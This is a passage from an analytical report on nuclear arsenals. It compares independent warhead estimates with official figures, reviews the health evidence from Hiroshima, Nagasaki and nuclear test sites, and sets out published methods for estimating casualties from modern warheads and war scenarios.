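| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
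| **World** | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

About 2,100 to 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts the combined yield of the 9,745 usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. That is an average of roughly 200 kilotons per warhead.

Two figures for deployed warheads are in circulation. Kristensen and colleagues list about 3,912 deployed strategic warheads and about 100 non-strategic ones, which are American bombs at air bases in Europe. Together they make up SIPRI's total of 4,012. SIPRI's total for January 2025 happened to be 3,912 as well, so comparing it with the strategic figure alone would wrongly suggest that nothing changed in a year.

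The deployed figures for China and India are especially doubtful. Both countries have traditionally stored warheads away from their missiles. SIPRI's estimate of 34 deployed warheads for China is based partly on private remarks by US officials that Chinese submarines may carry nuclear weapons on patrol. The figure of 12 for India is based on the assumption that one submarine occasionally carries them on patrol.

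### Checking the estimates against official figures

The fairest test of an estimate is to compare it with an official number published later. In early 2024 the federation put the US military stockpile at 3,708 warheads. That summer the US government declassified the actual figure for September 2023, which was 3,748, so the estimate was only about 1 percent too low. However, the analysts already had an official figure of 3,750 for September 2020, so they only had to estimate the changes since then.

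They did worse on retired warheads, estimating about a third fewer than the official figure of 2,000, partly because they had assumed faster dismantlement. The government's dismantlement figures for 2018 to 2020 turned out far lower than outsiders had expected, with only 184 warheads dismantled in 2020.

The last New START declaration, in March 2023, listed 1,419 deployed US strategic warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. SIPRI's figure is higher, at 1,670, mostly because the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. SIPRI counts about 1,370 warheads on missiles and 300 weapons at bomber bases. Replacing those 300 weapons with one warhead for each of the roughly 50 deployed bombers gives 1,420, almost exactly the declared number. The two counts are consistent but not independent, because the analysts used the treaty totals to build their estimates.

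Russia's arsenal is a harder test of open-source estimates. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, told Congress that Russia had "approximately 4,600 nuclear warheads", 2,600 of them for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for shorter-range ones. Kristensen and colleagues write that the US government had not disclosed such a figure for more than three decades. SIPRI's estimate for January 2025 was 4,309, about 6 percent lower.

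The analysts could match Correll's strategic number, but they raised their estimate of non-strategic warheads to 1,794. Their total is now 4,400, still 200 below Correll's. They read Correll's "approximately" and "up to" as signs that the real number is under 4,600, since US intelligence has for years given a range of 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads. That is reasonable, but Correll's figure is also an estimate, so the comparison can't show who is right. The small gap does suggest that independent estimates of Russia's stockpile are unlikely to be wrong by thousands.

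Estimates for China have moved much further over time. An older overview on the Federation of American Scientists website put China's arsenal at about 200 warheads, half as many as analysts had previously thought.

### The weakest figures and the loss of official data

Kristensen and colleagues are most confident in their figures for the United States, Britain and France, followed by Russia and then China, and least confident in those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Indian, Pakistani and Western governments do not publish how many warheads India and Pakistan have. The analysts think Israel has enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads but estimate that it has only 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles available to carry them and on US intelligence estimates.

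These four countries together have about 510 warheads, so their figures hardly affect the world total. If all four estimates were off by a third in the same direction, the number of usable warheads would change by about 170, less than the gap between Correll's figure for Russia and SIPRI's. An error of that size would matter far more for estimating the harm from a war between India and Pakistan.

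Several governments that used to publish figures have stopped:

- **United States:** The first Trump administration stopped disclosing the stockpile in 2019. The Biden administration released figures in 2021, refused to update them for two years, and then published the number for September 2023, which is still the latest.
- **United Kingdom:** Since 2021 the government has not disclosed its operational stockpile or its numbers of deployed warheads and missiles.
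- **France:** President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.
- **Russia:** It has published no treaty data on deployed warheads since September 2022.
- **China:** It has never published the size of its arsenal. It also stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA, and its last declaration covers the end of 2016.

This secrecy makes Britain's announced changes hard to check. In 2010 the government promised to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. Analysts believe the cut never happened, and in 2021 the government raised its ceiling from 225 to 260. If Britain builds up to that ceiling, outsiders may have no official figure to confirm it.

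### Fewer warheads in total, more of them usable

Between January 2025 and January 2026, SIPRI's estimate of usable warheads rose by 131, from 9,614 to 9,745, while its estimate of retired warheads fell by 185, from 2,627 to 2,442. The estimated total inventory therefore fell by 54. Dismantling retired warheads reduces the total but not the number that militaries could use.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The number has grown by 473, or about 5 percent, since its low in 2017. China accounts for most of the increase, as its stockpile has doubled in about five years.

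The real increase in 2025 was probably smaller than the estimated 131 warheads. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, but SIPRI attributes that increase largely to its own reassessment of Russia's non-strategic weapons, so most of the 91 were probably in the arsenal already. SIPRI presents the other 40 (20 for China and 10 each for India and North Korea) as actual growth, although these are also estimates. The Ban Monitor gives an increase of 141 for the same year because it starts from a slightly lower figure for 2025.

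Similar revisions affect the count of retired warheads. SIPRI added 80 French warheads to this category in 2026, but they came from missiles that France had probably unloaded by late 2023. Without this addition, the world total would have fallen by 134 instead of 54. SIPRI states that each year's data replace everything it published before, so subtracting one yearbook's figures from another's can mix real changes with corrections.

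The total may also start to rise. SIPRI expects this in the coming years because dismantlement is slowing while countries are deploying new weapons faster (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

### Where further growth could come from

China has the fastest-growing arsenal. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To grow from 620 warheads to 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, and SIPRI estimates that it added 20 in 2025. Giving one warhead to each of the roughly 170 silos that SIPRI treats as unarmed would bring the total to only about 790, so China would also need more missiles, or more warheads on each one, to reach 1,000.

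According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon's forecast for China appears to extend the growth rate from 2019–2023 through the end of the decade. The Pentagon says in its latest report that production has slowed, but it keeps the forecast. It also used to project about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but has left that number out of its reports since 2023.

Older American forecasts of China's arsenal were too high, and more recent ones may have been too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider sees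 this as a reason to expect faster growth, but the slowdown that the Pentagon reported in the same year is evidence against that.

The supply of nuclear material roughly limits how many warheads China can build. The panel estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that adding 1,000 more by 2035 would require new production. China is building two fast-breeder reactors, which it says are civilian. By some estimates, they could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kilograms each.

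Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current US stockpile, so the forecasts do not support the common claim that China is about to match the United States.

Britain's new ceiling would allow 35 more warheads than SIPRI estimates it has now. Macron has ordered an increase in French warheads without giving a number, and France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035. SIPRI expects North Korea's stockpile to grow and thinks Pakistan's might.

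Deployed arsenals could grow fastest by using warheads that already exist. The United States has about 1,930 in storage, which *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) describes as a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises. Its 400 land-based missiles each carry one warhead, but half of them could carry three. Its submarine missiles carry an average of four or five and could carry eight. New START has expired, so no treaty prevents the United States or Russia from deploying more warheads.

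*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that the United States and Russia could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. SIPRI's figures support this for the United States, which has about 3,500 strategic warheads and deploys 1,670 of them. But several hundred of the stored warheads are due to be retired before 2030, which would leave fewer available to deploy.

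Russia has less in reserve. Deploying its 810 stored strategic warheads would increase its deployed force by about 45 percent, down from the 60 percent that Korda and Kristensen calculated in 2023. Russia would need new warheads to double its deployed force.

Loading stored warheads would not change the size of either military stockpile, but building new weapons would. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, and depending on which warhead it chooses, the missile could bring the first significant increase in the US stockpile since 1996.

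## The observed record: Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear testing

Only two nuclear weapons have exploded over cities, so direct evidence of what such weapons do to people comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and from communities near test sites. Much of it is the work of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), an institute in the two cities that the Japanese and US governments fund jointly.

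The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 600 metres above the city on 6 August 1945 with a yield of 16 kilotons, according to RERF's *A Brief Description* (2014). Other sources put the yield at 15 kilotons. The Nagasaki bomb exploded three days later at 503 metres with a yield of 21 kilotons. About half of each bomb's energy went into blast, 35 percent into heat and 15 percent into radiation.

### How many people died

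Estimates of the death toll differ by tens of thousands. RERF's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* gives 90,000 to 166,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months. That is a quarter to a half of the people in Hiroshima and a fifth to a third of those in Nagasaki. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) gives the two cities' own figures for deaths by the end of 1945, which are about 140,000 in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki.

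The death tolls in Hiroshima and Nagasaki are uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people were in each city when it was bombed. The bombs also destroyed military personnel records and killed whole families, leaving nobody to report the deaths. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces most published figures to two sets of estimates. US military teams in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In 1977, Japanese and foreign scientists raised these figures to 140,000 and 70,000, after adding groups that the earlier counts had missed, such as commuters and Korean forced labourers. *Cohort study profile*, a 2024 paper describing a study of Korean survivors, puts Korean deaths alone at about 40,000, which would account for two fifths of the gap between the totals. Wellerstein thinks the evidence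 cannot settle which set is right. The higher one at least includes people known to have been there.

### Distance and cause of death

Death rates fell steeply with distance from the hypocentre, the point on the ground directly below the explosion. The rates below come from casualty figures in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a US government handbook last revised in 1977.

| Distance from the hypocentre | Killed in Hiroshima | Killed in Nagasaki |
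|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 86% | 88% |
| 1 to 2.5 km | 27% | 34% |
| 2.5 to 5 km | 2% | 1% |

These rates belong to the lower set of estimates. The handbook assumes that Hiroshima had about 256,000 people, of whom 68,000 died. Applying that death rate to the 340,000 to 350,000 people in RERF's estimate gives roughly 92,000 deaths, near the bottom of RERF's range. A larger population therefore explains only part of the difference between the low and high totals.

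The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb and killed a similar or larger share of the people near it, but fewer people in all. It missed the city centre and exploded over the Urakami valley, whose hills sheltered other districts. By the handbook's figures, 59,000 people were within 2.5 kilometres of the hypocentre, compared with 176,000 in Hiroshima.

Shelter greatly improved the chance of survival. About half of all people at 1,000 to 1,200 metres in Hiroshima survived, but Wellerstein reports that about 98 percent of schoolchildren at roughly one kilometre died. Many of the city's schoolchildren were outdoors that morning, clearing firebreaks. RERF states that all unshielded people within about 1.2 kilometres suffered fatal burns. The blast wrecked wooden houses out to 2 kilometres, and the heat burned exposed skin up to 3.5 kilometres away in Hiroshima and 4 kilometres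 away in Nagasaki.

RERF attributes 20 to 30 percent of the deaths to burns from the heat flash. It gives no shares for blast and radiation, because people closest to the explosion received fatal amounts of both. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose teams inspected the cities in late 1945, reported one estimate that radiation caused 7 to 8 percent of deaths, but most medical investigators thought the share was at least 15 to 20 percent. The rest died mainly from collapsing buildings, flying debris and the fires that followed.

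### Why only Hiroshima had a firestorm

The heat flash set fire to paper, cloth and dry wood across Hiroshima, and the blast overturned charcoal stoves and broke electrical wiring, starting more fires. The fires merged, and about 20 minutes after the explosion a wind began to blow towards them from all sides. Within two to three hours it had reached 50 to 65 kilometres an hour. The fire burned out 11 to 13 square kilometres. Researchers often start from this burned area when they estimate how much soot a burning city would produce.

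Hiroshima stands on a flat river delta, and the bomb exploded near the centre of a dense ring of wooden buildings, so fires started on every side at once. The weather was calm. In Nagasaki the hills blocked much of the heat, the built-up area was narrow and broken up by slopes and water, and the prevailing wind pushed the fire up the valley towards land with little to burn. Fire destroyed about 5 to 7 square kilometres of Nagasaki. Two cities are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, so it is hard to say which modern cities would burn like Hiroshima.

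### The loss of medical care

An early Japanese estimate, which *How Many Were killed?* reproduces from a 1967 United Nations report, gives 84,000 wounded in Hiroshima and 41,000 in Nagasaki. Hiroshima had few people left to treat its wounded. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, the attack killed or injured over 90 percent of the city's more than 200 doctors, and about 30 could work normally a month later. The bomb also killed or injured 1,654 of 1,780 nurses and left only 3 of 45 civilian hospitals usable. In Nagasaki, the medical college and its hospital stood about 700 metres from the hypocentre.

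Most of the wounded therefore went without proper treatment for burns, blood loss and infection. This was especially dangerous for people with radiation sickness, because radiation kills the bone marrow cells that make blood, leaving the body unable to stop bleeding or fight infection. Deaths from this cause peaked about a month after the bombings. RERF examined records of about 7,600 people who had been inside Japanese houses within 1,600 metres of the Hiroshima hypocentre, and calculated that half of those who received a bone-marrow dose of 2.9 to 3.3 gray died within 60 days. A United Nations scientific committee estimates that the dose that kills half of those exposed is about 2.5 gray without medical help and 5 gray or more with good care, so losing the hospitals roughly halved the dose that people could survive.

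### The Life Span Study

Cancers caused by radiation look like other cancers, so researchers can detect them only by comparing large groups of people over many years. The Life Span Study, which draws on a survey of survivors taken with Japan's 1950 census, covers 120,321 people. Of these, 93,741 were within 10 kilometres of a hypocentre and 26,580 were not in either city when the bombs exploded. Researchers follow them through death certificates and, since 1958, local cancer registries.

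Interviewers asked each survivor where they had been, what stood between them and the explosion, and which way they were facing. Physicists estimated each person's dose by combining the answers with calculations of each bomb's output and with tests in Nevada that measured how much radiation a Japanese-style wooden house kept out. RERF puts the error in an individual dose at about 35 percent. Most doses were small. Kamiya and colleagues report that 80 percent of the cohort received less than 0.1 gray and only 2 percent received 1 gray or more.

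Leukaemia appeared first, about two years after the bombings, and the excess peaked at six to eight years. RERF's analysis for 1950 to 2001 found 192 cases among cohort members with doses of at least 0.005 gray and attributed 94 of them to radiation. Above 1 gray, it attributed 57 of 64 cases to radiation.

Solid cancers, such as those of the stomach, lung and breast, began to exceed normal rates about ten years after exposure. Between 1958 and 1998 RERF counted 7,851 cases among people with at least 0.005 gray and attributed 850, or 11 percent, to radiation. For someone who received 1 gray at age 30, the risk of solid cancer at 70 was 47 percent higher than normal. The increased risk has lasted for decades and was generally greater for women and for people exposed as children.

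The study covers only about half of all survivors. Scaling up its results, RERF estimates that radiation had caused about 1,900 cancers among all survivors by 2000, equal to around 1 percent of the number of people who died in 1945. The bombs also raised later death rates from heart, lung and digestive diseases. RERF's mortality analysis up to 2003 attributed 353 deaths from diseases other than cancer to radiation, compared with 527 from solid cancer.

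Radiation also harmed children in the womb. A 1952 study examined 205 children exposed in Hiroshima during the first half of pregnancy. Of the 11 whose mothers were within 1,200 metres of the explosion, 7 had small heads and intellectual disabilities, compared with none of the other 194 (Wakeford and Laurier, 2025, *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*).

A recent dispute concerns the radiation left behind after the explosions (residual radiation), which RERF's doses omit. RERF argues that this radiation was too small to change the results. Members of a relief unit who worked in Hiroshima from 7 to 13 August received about 13 millisieverts on average (for gamma rays, 1,000 millisieverts equal 1 gray). Ohtaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*, analysed the deaths of 43,056 Hiroshima survivors and found unexpectedly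 high cancer mortality west of the hypocentre. They inferred that men there had received more than 2,000 millisieverts from residual radiation. *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, a 2026 commentary, notes that this is about a hundred times the earlier estimates of 20 to 30 millisieverts. The pattern of deaths is real and nobody has fully explained it, but a dose inferred from cancer rates is weaker evidence than one based on measured contamination.

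### Survivors' children

Many survivors feared that radiation would harm children they conceived later. Researchers have followed about 77,000 people born in the two cities between 1946 and 1984 and have found no clear effect of their parents' exposure on birth defects, cancer or death rates. In one of these studies, Izumi, Koyama and colleagues tracked 40,487 of these people up to 1997 and found that cancer incidence did not rise with either parent's dose (*Cancer incidence in children and young adults did not increase*, 2003).

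This does not prove there was no effect. Wakeford and Laurier note that geneticists predicted in the 1950s that any effect would be too small to detect among ordinary illnesses. They also describe a 2021 reanalysis of early birth records that linked parents' combined dose to deaths within 14 days of birth. The link was statistically weak, and poverty near the hypocentres could explain it. *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans*, a 2025 study, argues that health surveys can miss subtle genetic changes that sequencing would reveal, but it calls genetic studies of British test veterans' children unclear. RERF plans to sequence the genomes of survivors and their children. The existing studies do rule out the large increase in inherited disease that many people expect.

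### Communities near the test sites

Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, about a quarter of them in the atmosphere. Ground-level tests provide evidence about local fallout that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki cannot.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton device, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, with two and a half times the yield its designers had expected. Radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap, about 160 kilometres away, and the US Navy took about two days to evacuate the people there. They suffered skin burns, hair loss and falling blood counts. None died of acute radiation sickness, but most of those who were under ten at the time later developed lumps in the thyroid, a gland that absorbs radioactive iodine.

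Other cancers are harder to trace to the test. Adams, in *Late Medical Consequences of Exposure to Radioactive*, compared fatal cancers among people from Rongelap and Utirik, a more distant atoll, with those in an unexposed group, and warned that the numbers were too small for an excess to show up easily. In 2010 the US National Cancer Institute estimated doses across the islands and applied known risk rates, which are based largely on the Japanese survivors. It calculated that fallout would cause 55 percent of all cancers among the 82 people on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, and about 170 extra cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, an increase of less than 2 percent over the number expected without fallout. Because these projections rely on the Japanese risk rates, they cannot test whether those rates apply to fallout.

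Data from villages around Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, offer a partial test of the findings from Japan. The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests there between 1949 and 1989, more than 100 of them above ground. Bauer and colleagues, in a 2005 paper in *Radiation Research*, followed 19,545 people from exposed and comparison villages and found that deaths from solid cancer rose with dose. The excess was 177 percent per sievert in the whole group and 81 percent after a correction for differences between the villages, compared with 42 percent per gray among Japanese survivors. The comparison is uncertain because the village doses are. Measurements of bricks from Dolon, one of the worst affected villages, suggested a dose well below earlier estimates. If doses were lower throughout the region, the risk per unit of dose would be even further above the Japanese figure.

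The worldwide toll of fallout is even more contested. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a disarmament group, estimated that atmospheric tests would eventually cause about 2.4 million cancer deaths. The group assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Most radiation protection bodies make the same assumption as a precaution, but the survivor data cannot confirm it at doses as low as the few millisieverts that fallout added to the average person's exposure.

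For some communities, the public record is largely testimony. Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman from South Australia, said in December that British tests in 1953 blinded her father, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). She spoke during the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which obliges its parties to help victims of nuclear tests.

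### How far the evidence reaches

The Life Span Study began five years after the bombings, so it excludes everyone who died before then. Its members had lived through wartime shortages and received most of their radiation in a single burst. Its risk estimates are therefore less certain for well-fed populations and for people who receive small doses over weeks from fallout.

The two bombs were also small by present standards. A 100-kiloton warhead would cause a different mix of injuries as well as more of them. RERF reports that the radiation dose halved with every 200 metres of distance, so a bomb six times as powerful would deliver the same dose only about 500 metres further out, but its heat would cause burns at roughly twice the distance. It would therefore burn many more people who were too far away to receive a dangerous dose of prompt radiation, and Hiroshima's death rates would understate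 its death rates at the same distances.

Both bombs were air bursts, so the bombings provide no evidence of how fallout from a ground burst would affect people downwind. Buildings in Hiroshima and Nagasaki also differed from those in most cities today. Hiroshima's wooden houses burned easily, while a modern city has more concrete and steel but also more plastics, fuel and vehicles.

Relief teams entered Hiroshima from undamaged towns nearby, and trains carried wounded people out of Nagasaki on the day of the attack. A country that lost many cities at once would have far fewer undamaged hospitals for its wounded.

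## Casualty calculations: immediate deaths from today's weapons

Analysts estimate how many people a modern warhead would kill by starting from the death rates at Hiroshima, adjusting them for a larger explosion and applying them to a map of where people live. Two estimates for the same attack can differ by a factor of four, mainly because analysts disagree about how many people the fires would kill.

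### How a casualty estimate is built

An analyst first chooses a yield and a burst height, which determine how strong the blast, heat and radiation are at each distance from the hypocentre. The analyst then assigns a death rate to each distance and multiplies it by the number of people there, taken from a population map.

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, did this for 15-kiloton bombs. These are so close in yield to the Hiroshima bomb that the team could use the city's death rates directly. They fitted a smooth curve to the rates:

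death rate at distance r = exp(−r² / 2σ²), where σ = 1.15 kilometres

The curve gives a death rate of 100 percent at the hypocentre, 69 percent at 1 kilometre, 22 percent at 2 kilometres and 3 percent at 3 kilometres. If people were evenly spread, deaths would equal the population density multiplied by 2πσ², which is about 8.3 square kilometres. One bomb over a district with 25,000 people per square kilometre would therefore kill about 208,000. Using a detailed population map, Toon and colleagues got almost the same number, 206,000, for the most crowded part of any US city. The equivalent figures are 503,000 for Pakistan, 571,000 for India and 760,000 for China.

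These are air bursts. A ground burst turns about 18 percent of its energy into heat, compared with 35 percent for an air burst, and its blast covers a smaller area, so the team halved the area in which people would die. Deaths from fallout make up some of the difference, and in total a ground burst kills about three quarters as many people as an air burst of the same yield.

The estimated death toll changes moderately with the inputs. Using an older set of Hiroshima death rates would lower it by about 30 percent. Assuming attacks on the ten largest cities in India and Pakistan, instead of the ten most crowded districts, would lower it by about a third. Toon and colleagues think the greatest uncertainty is which weapons a country would use and where it would aim them.

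### Scaling up from Hiroshima

Most of today's strategic warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, so analysts need a rule for scaling up its effects. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, explains the rule for blast. Blast energy fills a sphere around the explosion, and the sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. The pressure at the edge stays the same if the volume grows in proportion to the yield. The radius at which the blast reaches a given pressure therefore grows as the cube root of the yield, and the area on the ground grows as the yield to the power of two thirds.

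A 100-kiloton warhead has 6.7 times the yield of a 15-kiloton bomb. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so blast of a given strength reaches about 1.9 times as far and covers about 3.5 times the area.

The same rule explains why several small warheads destroy a larger area than one large warhead of the same total yield. A 1-megaton warhead has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton warhead but destroys only 4.6 times the area. Ten 100-kiloton warheads destroy ten times the area if their circles do not overlap, which is about 2.2 times as much as the 1-megaton warhead destroys.

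Heat scales differently because it spreads over the surface of a sphere instead of filling its volume. In perfectly clear air, the distance at which it can start fires would grow with the square root of the yield, so the area would grow in direct proportion to the yield. Real air absorbs and scatters some of the heat. With visibility of about 19 kilometres, Postol puts the radius of a mass fire at roughly 12 kilometres for 1 megaton and 4.5 kilometres for 100 kilotons. At those radii, ten 100-kiloton warheads would burn about 1.4 times the area of one 1-megaton warhead.

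Applying the blast rule to the Hiroshima curve gives a rough estimate of how many people one modern warhead could kill. Over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a 100-kiloton air burst would kill about 290,000 people. An 800-kiloton Russian warhead would kill about 1.2 million if the city were that dense for 10 kilometres in every direction. Most cities become less dense well before that distance, so the second figure is too high for all but the largest.

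### Blast or fire

The standard method for estimating immediate deaths uses the blast rule, which assumes that a larger warhead kills the same share of people at a given blast pressure as the Hiroshima bomb did. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, used this method. At Hiroshima, the pressure 1.5 kilometres from the hypocentre was about 5 pounds per square inch above normal, and about 30 percent of the people there died. A 1-megaton air burst produces that pressure 6.5 kilometres away, so the method assumes that 30 percent of the people at that distance would die.

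Postol objects that people 6.5 kilometres from a 1-megaton explosion would be much worse off than people 1.5 kilometres from the Hiroshima explosion. The blast would be equally strong, but they would receive three and a half times as much heat, enough to ignite almost any household material facing the fireball. Fires would start at once over about 450 square kilometres, roughly 40 times the area burned in Hiroshima. Simulations of such a fire give average air temperatures above the boiling point of water and winds of at least 55 kilometres an hour, even in a spread-out city. Few people near the middle of the fire could escape in time, and carbon monoxide could kill those who stayed in basements.

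Postol applied both methods to an attack with one 1-megaton warhead on each of the 100 largest US cities, using 1980s populations.

| Method | Deaths | Injured survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Blast-based | 14 to 15 million | 22 to 23 million |
| Fire-based | 36 to 56 million | 3 to 11 million |

The fire-based method gives fewer injured survivors because the fires kill many people whom the blast would only have injured.

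Postol assumed that everyone inside the fire would die, but there is little evidence for this. He found no reliable count of survivors from inside the firestorm caused by the 1943 bombing of Hamburg. A fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 burned about 41 square kilometres, nearly four times the area burned in Hiroshima, but killed a similar number of people. Postol thinks many escaped because the fire spread slowly and the streets stayed fairly clear, while a nuclear explosion would start fires everywhere at once and fill the streets with rubble. Even when he assumed that everyone uninjured by the blast would escape, he estimated 27 to 33 million deaths, about twice the blast-based figure.

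In *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) used a less extreme version of the fire model. They assumed that only half of the people in the outer 2 kilometres of the fire would die, and they varied the fire's radius from 8 to 15 kilometres. Their fire-based death tolls were 1.5 to 4.1 times the blast-based ones. This suggests that the standard method underestimates deaths from megaton warheads, but by an unknown amount.

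The case for fire-based estimates is weaker for smaller warheads. When Postol replaced 1-megaton warheads with 100-kiloton ones in an attack on 101 American factories, the fire-based toll fell from 25–37 million to about 8 million. He called the smaller figure more speculative because many people might escape a fire with a radius of only 4.5 kilometres. If none did, a 100-kiloton warhead would kill about 640,000 people in the city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, more than twice the blast-based figure. The dispute therefore matters more for Russia's 800-kiloton warheads than for the 90-kiloton warheads on US submarines.

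### Fallout from attacks on missile silos

Silos are far from big cities, but destroying them takes explosions at or near ground level, so fallout would cause most of the deaths. Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, simulated a US attack on the three new silo fields in northern and western China, with two 300-kiloton warheads for each of 270 silos. They ran the simulation with the recorded weather for each day of 2021.

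Each simulation begins with a mushroom cloud about 14 kilometres tall. Most of the radioactivity is more than 8 kilometres up, where fast winds usually blow east, towards China's crowded provinces. The software tracks the particles until they land, up to 48 hours later, and adds up the radiation they give off over two weeks. The dose rate is proportional to the time since the explosion to the power of −1.2, so it falls to about a tenth when that time increases sevenfold. The researchers reduced each person's dose according to the type of building they were likely to be in, and assumed that a dose of 4.1 gray would kill half the people who received it.

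On average, the attack killed 4.6 million people in China if people took shelter, or 18 million if nobody did. About 70 percent of the deaths came from the Ordos field, 700 kilometres west of Beijing. On the worst day, 13.9 million people died even with shelter. North Korea, South Korea, Japan and Mongolia together had about 15,000 deaths on average, but North Korea alone had 427,000 on its worst day.

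Philippe did a similar calculation for the United States, published in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*. It modeled an 800-kiloton warhead exploding at each of 450 silos in Colorado, Wyoming, Nebraska, Montana and North Dakota. The death toll averaged 1.4 million and ranged from 340,000 with the winds of 1 July to 4.6 million with those of 2 December. These figures assume that people get a warning and stay in shelter for at least four days. Without adequate shelter, the toll could be twice as high.

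Besides the weather, the amount of fallout depends on the choice of warhead and the share of its yield that comes from fission. Assumptions different from Philippe and Stepanov's could multiply the fallout by 0.3 to 2.4. Newer fuses allow a warhead to destroy a silo by exploding slightly above the ground, which would roughly halve the fallout on average, although planners might still want the second warhead to explode on the surface. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out radiation from inhaled dust and from contaminated food and water.

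### War scenarios

Toon and colleagues also modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's most crowded districts, a combined yield of 1.5 megatons. About 12.4 million people die in India and 9.2 million in Pakistan, and another 22 million are injured. The total of more than 21 million deaths is about half the number killed worldwide in the Second World War.

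This scenario is severe because every bomb explodes over a crowded district, whereas both countries would probably also attack military targets and some weapons would fail. It is mild because the two countries' combined arsenals have grown from the team's estimate of 137 warheads in 2003 to about 360 now, and some of these may be more powerful than 15 kilotons.

Plan A is a simulation of a war between Russia and NATO, by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere. Glaser (2022), in *Plan A*, describes how it unfolds:

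1. Russia fires a nuclear warning shot to halt a NATO advance, and NATO answers with one tactical weapon.
2. Russia attacks NATO bases and troops with 300 warheads, and NATO replies with about 180. Immediate casualties are 2.6 million.
3. NATO launches 600 warheads at Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia launches its missiles before they are destroyed. Casualties are 3.4 million in 45 minutes.
4. Each side attacks the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres with 5 to 10 warheads each. Casualties are 85.3 million in 45 minutes.

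The simulated war causes 91.5 million casualties, including 34.1 million deaths. The last stage causes 93 percent of the casualties with 300 to 600 warheads, while the earlier stages cause about 6 million with more than 1,000. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation is not a forecast. Its death toll is probably too low for the war it describes because it leaves out fallout. The 600 warheads aimed at Russian nuclear forces would produce a great deal of fallout if many exploded at ground level.

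Casualty estimates for attacks on nuclear forces have varied enormously. In 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that a limited attack on American military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. A panel organised by the Office of Technology Assessment then criticised the Pentagon's assumptions, including that city dwellers would find shelters stocked for 30 days. The Pentagon revised its estimates in 1975 and put deaths from a comprehensive attack on missile, bomber and submarine bases at 3 to 16 million.

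Daugherty and colleagues later calculated that almost 3,000 warheads would kill 13 to 34 million people. They added command posts, naval ports and weapon stores to the targets, allowed for mass fires and included deaths from cancer. They also calculated that 99 one-megaton warheads on bomber bases, ports, weapon stores and command sites near cities could kill more than 10 million.

The table compares these results. The last column, calculated by simple division, shows how much the toll depends on the choice of target.

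| Scenario | Warheads | Deaths | Deaths per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in India and Pakistan (Toon and colleagues) | 100 of 15 kt | 21.6 million | 216,000 |
| Russia and NATO, all stages (Glaser) | more than 1,400 | 34.1 million | under 25,000 |
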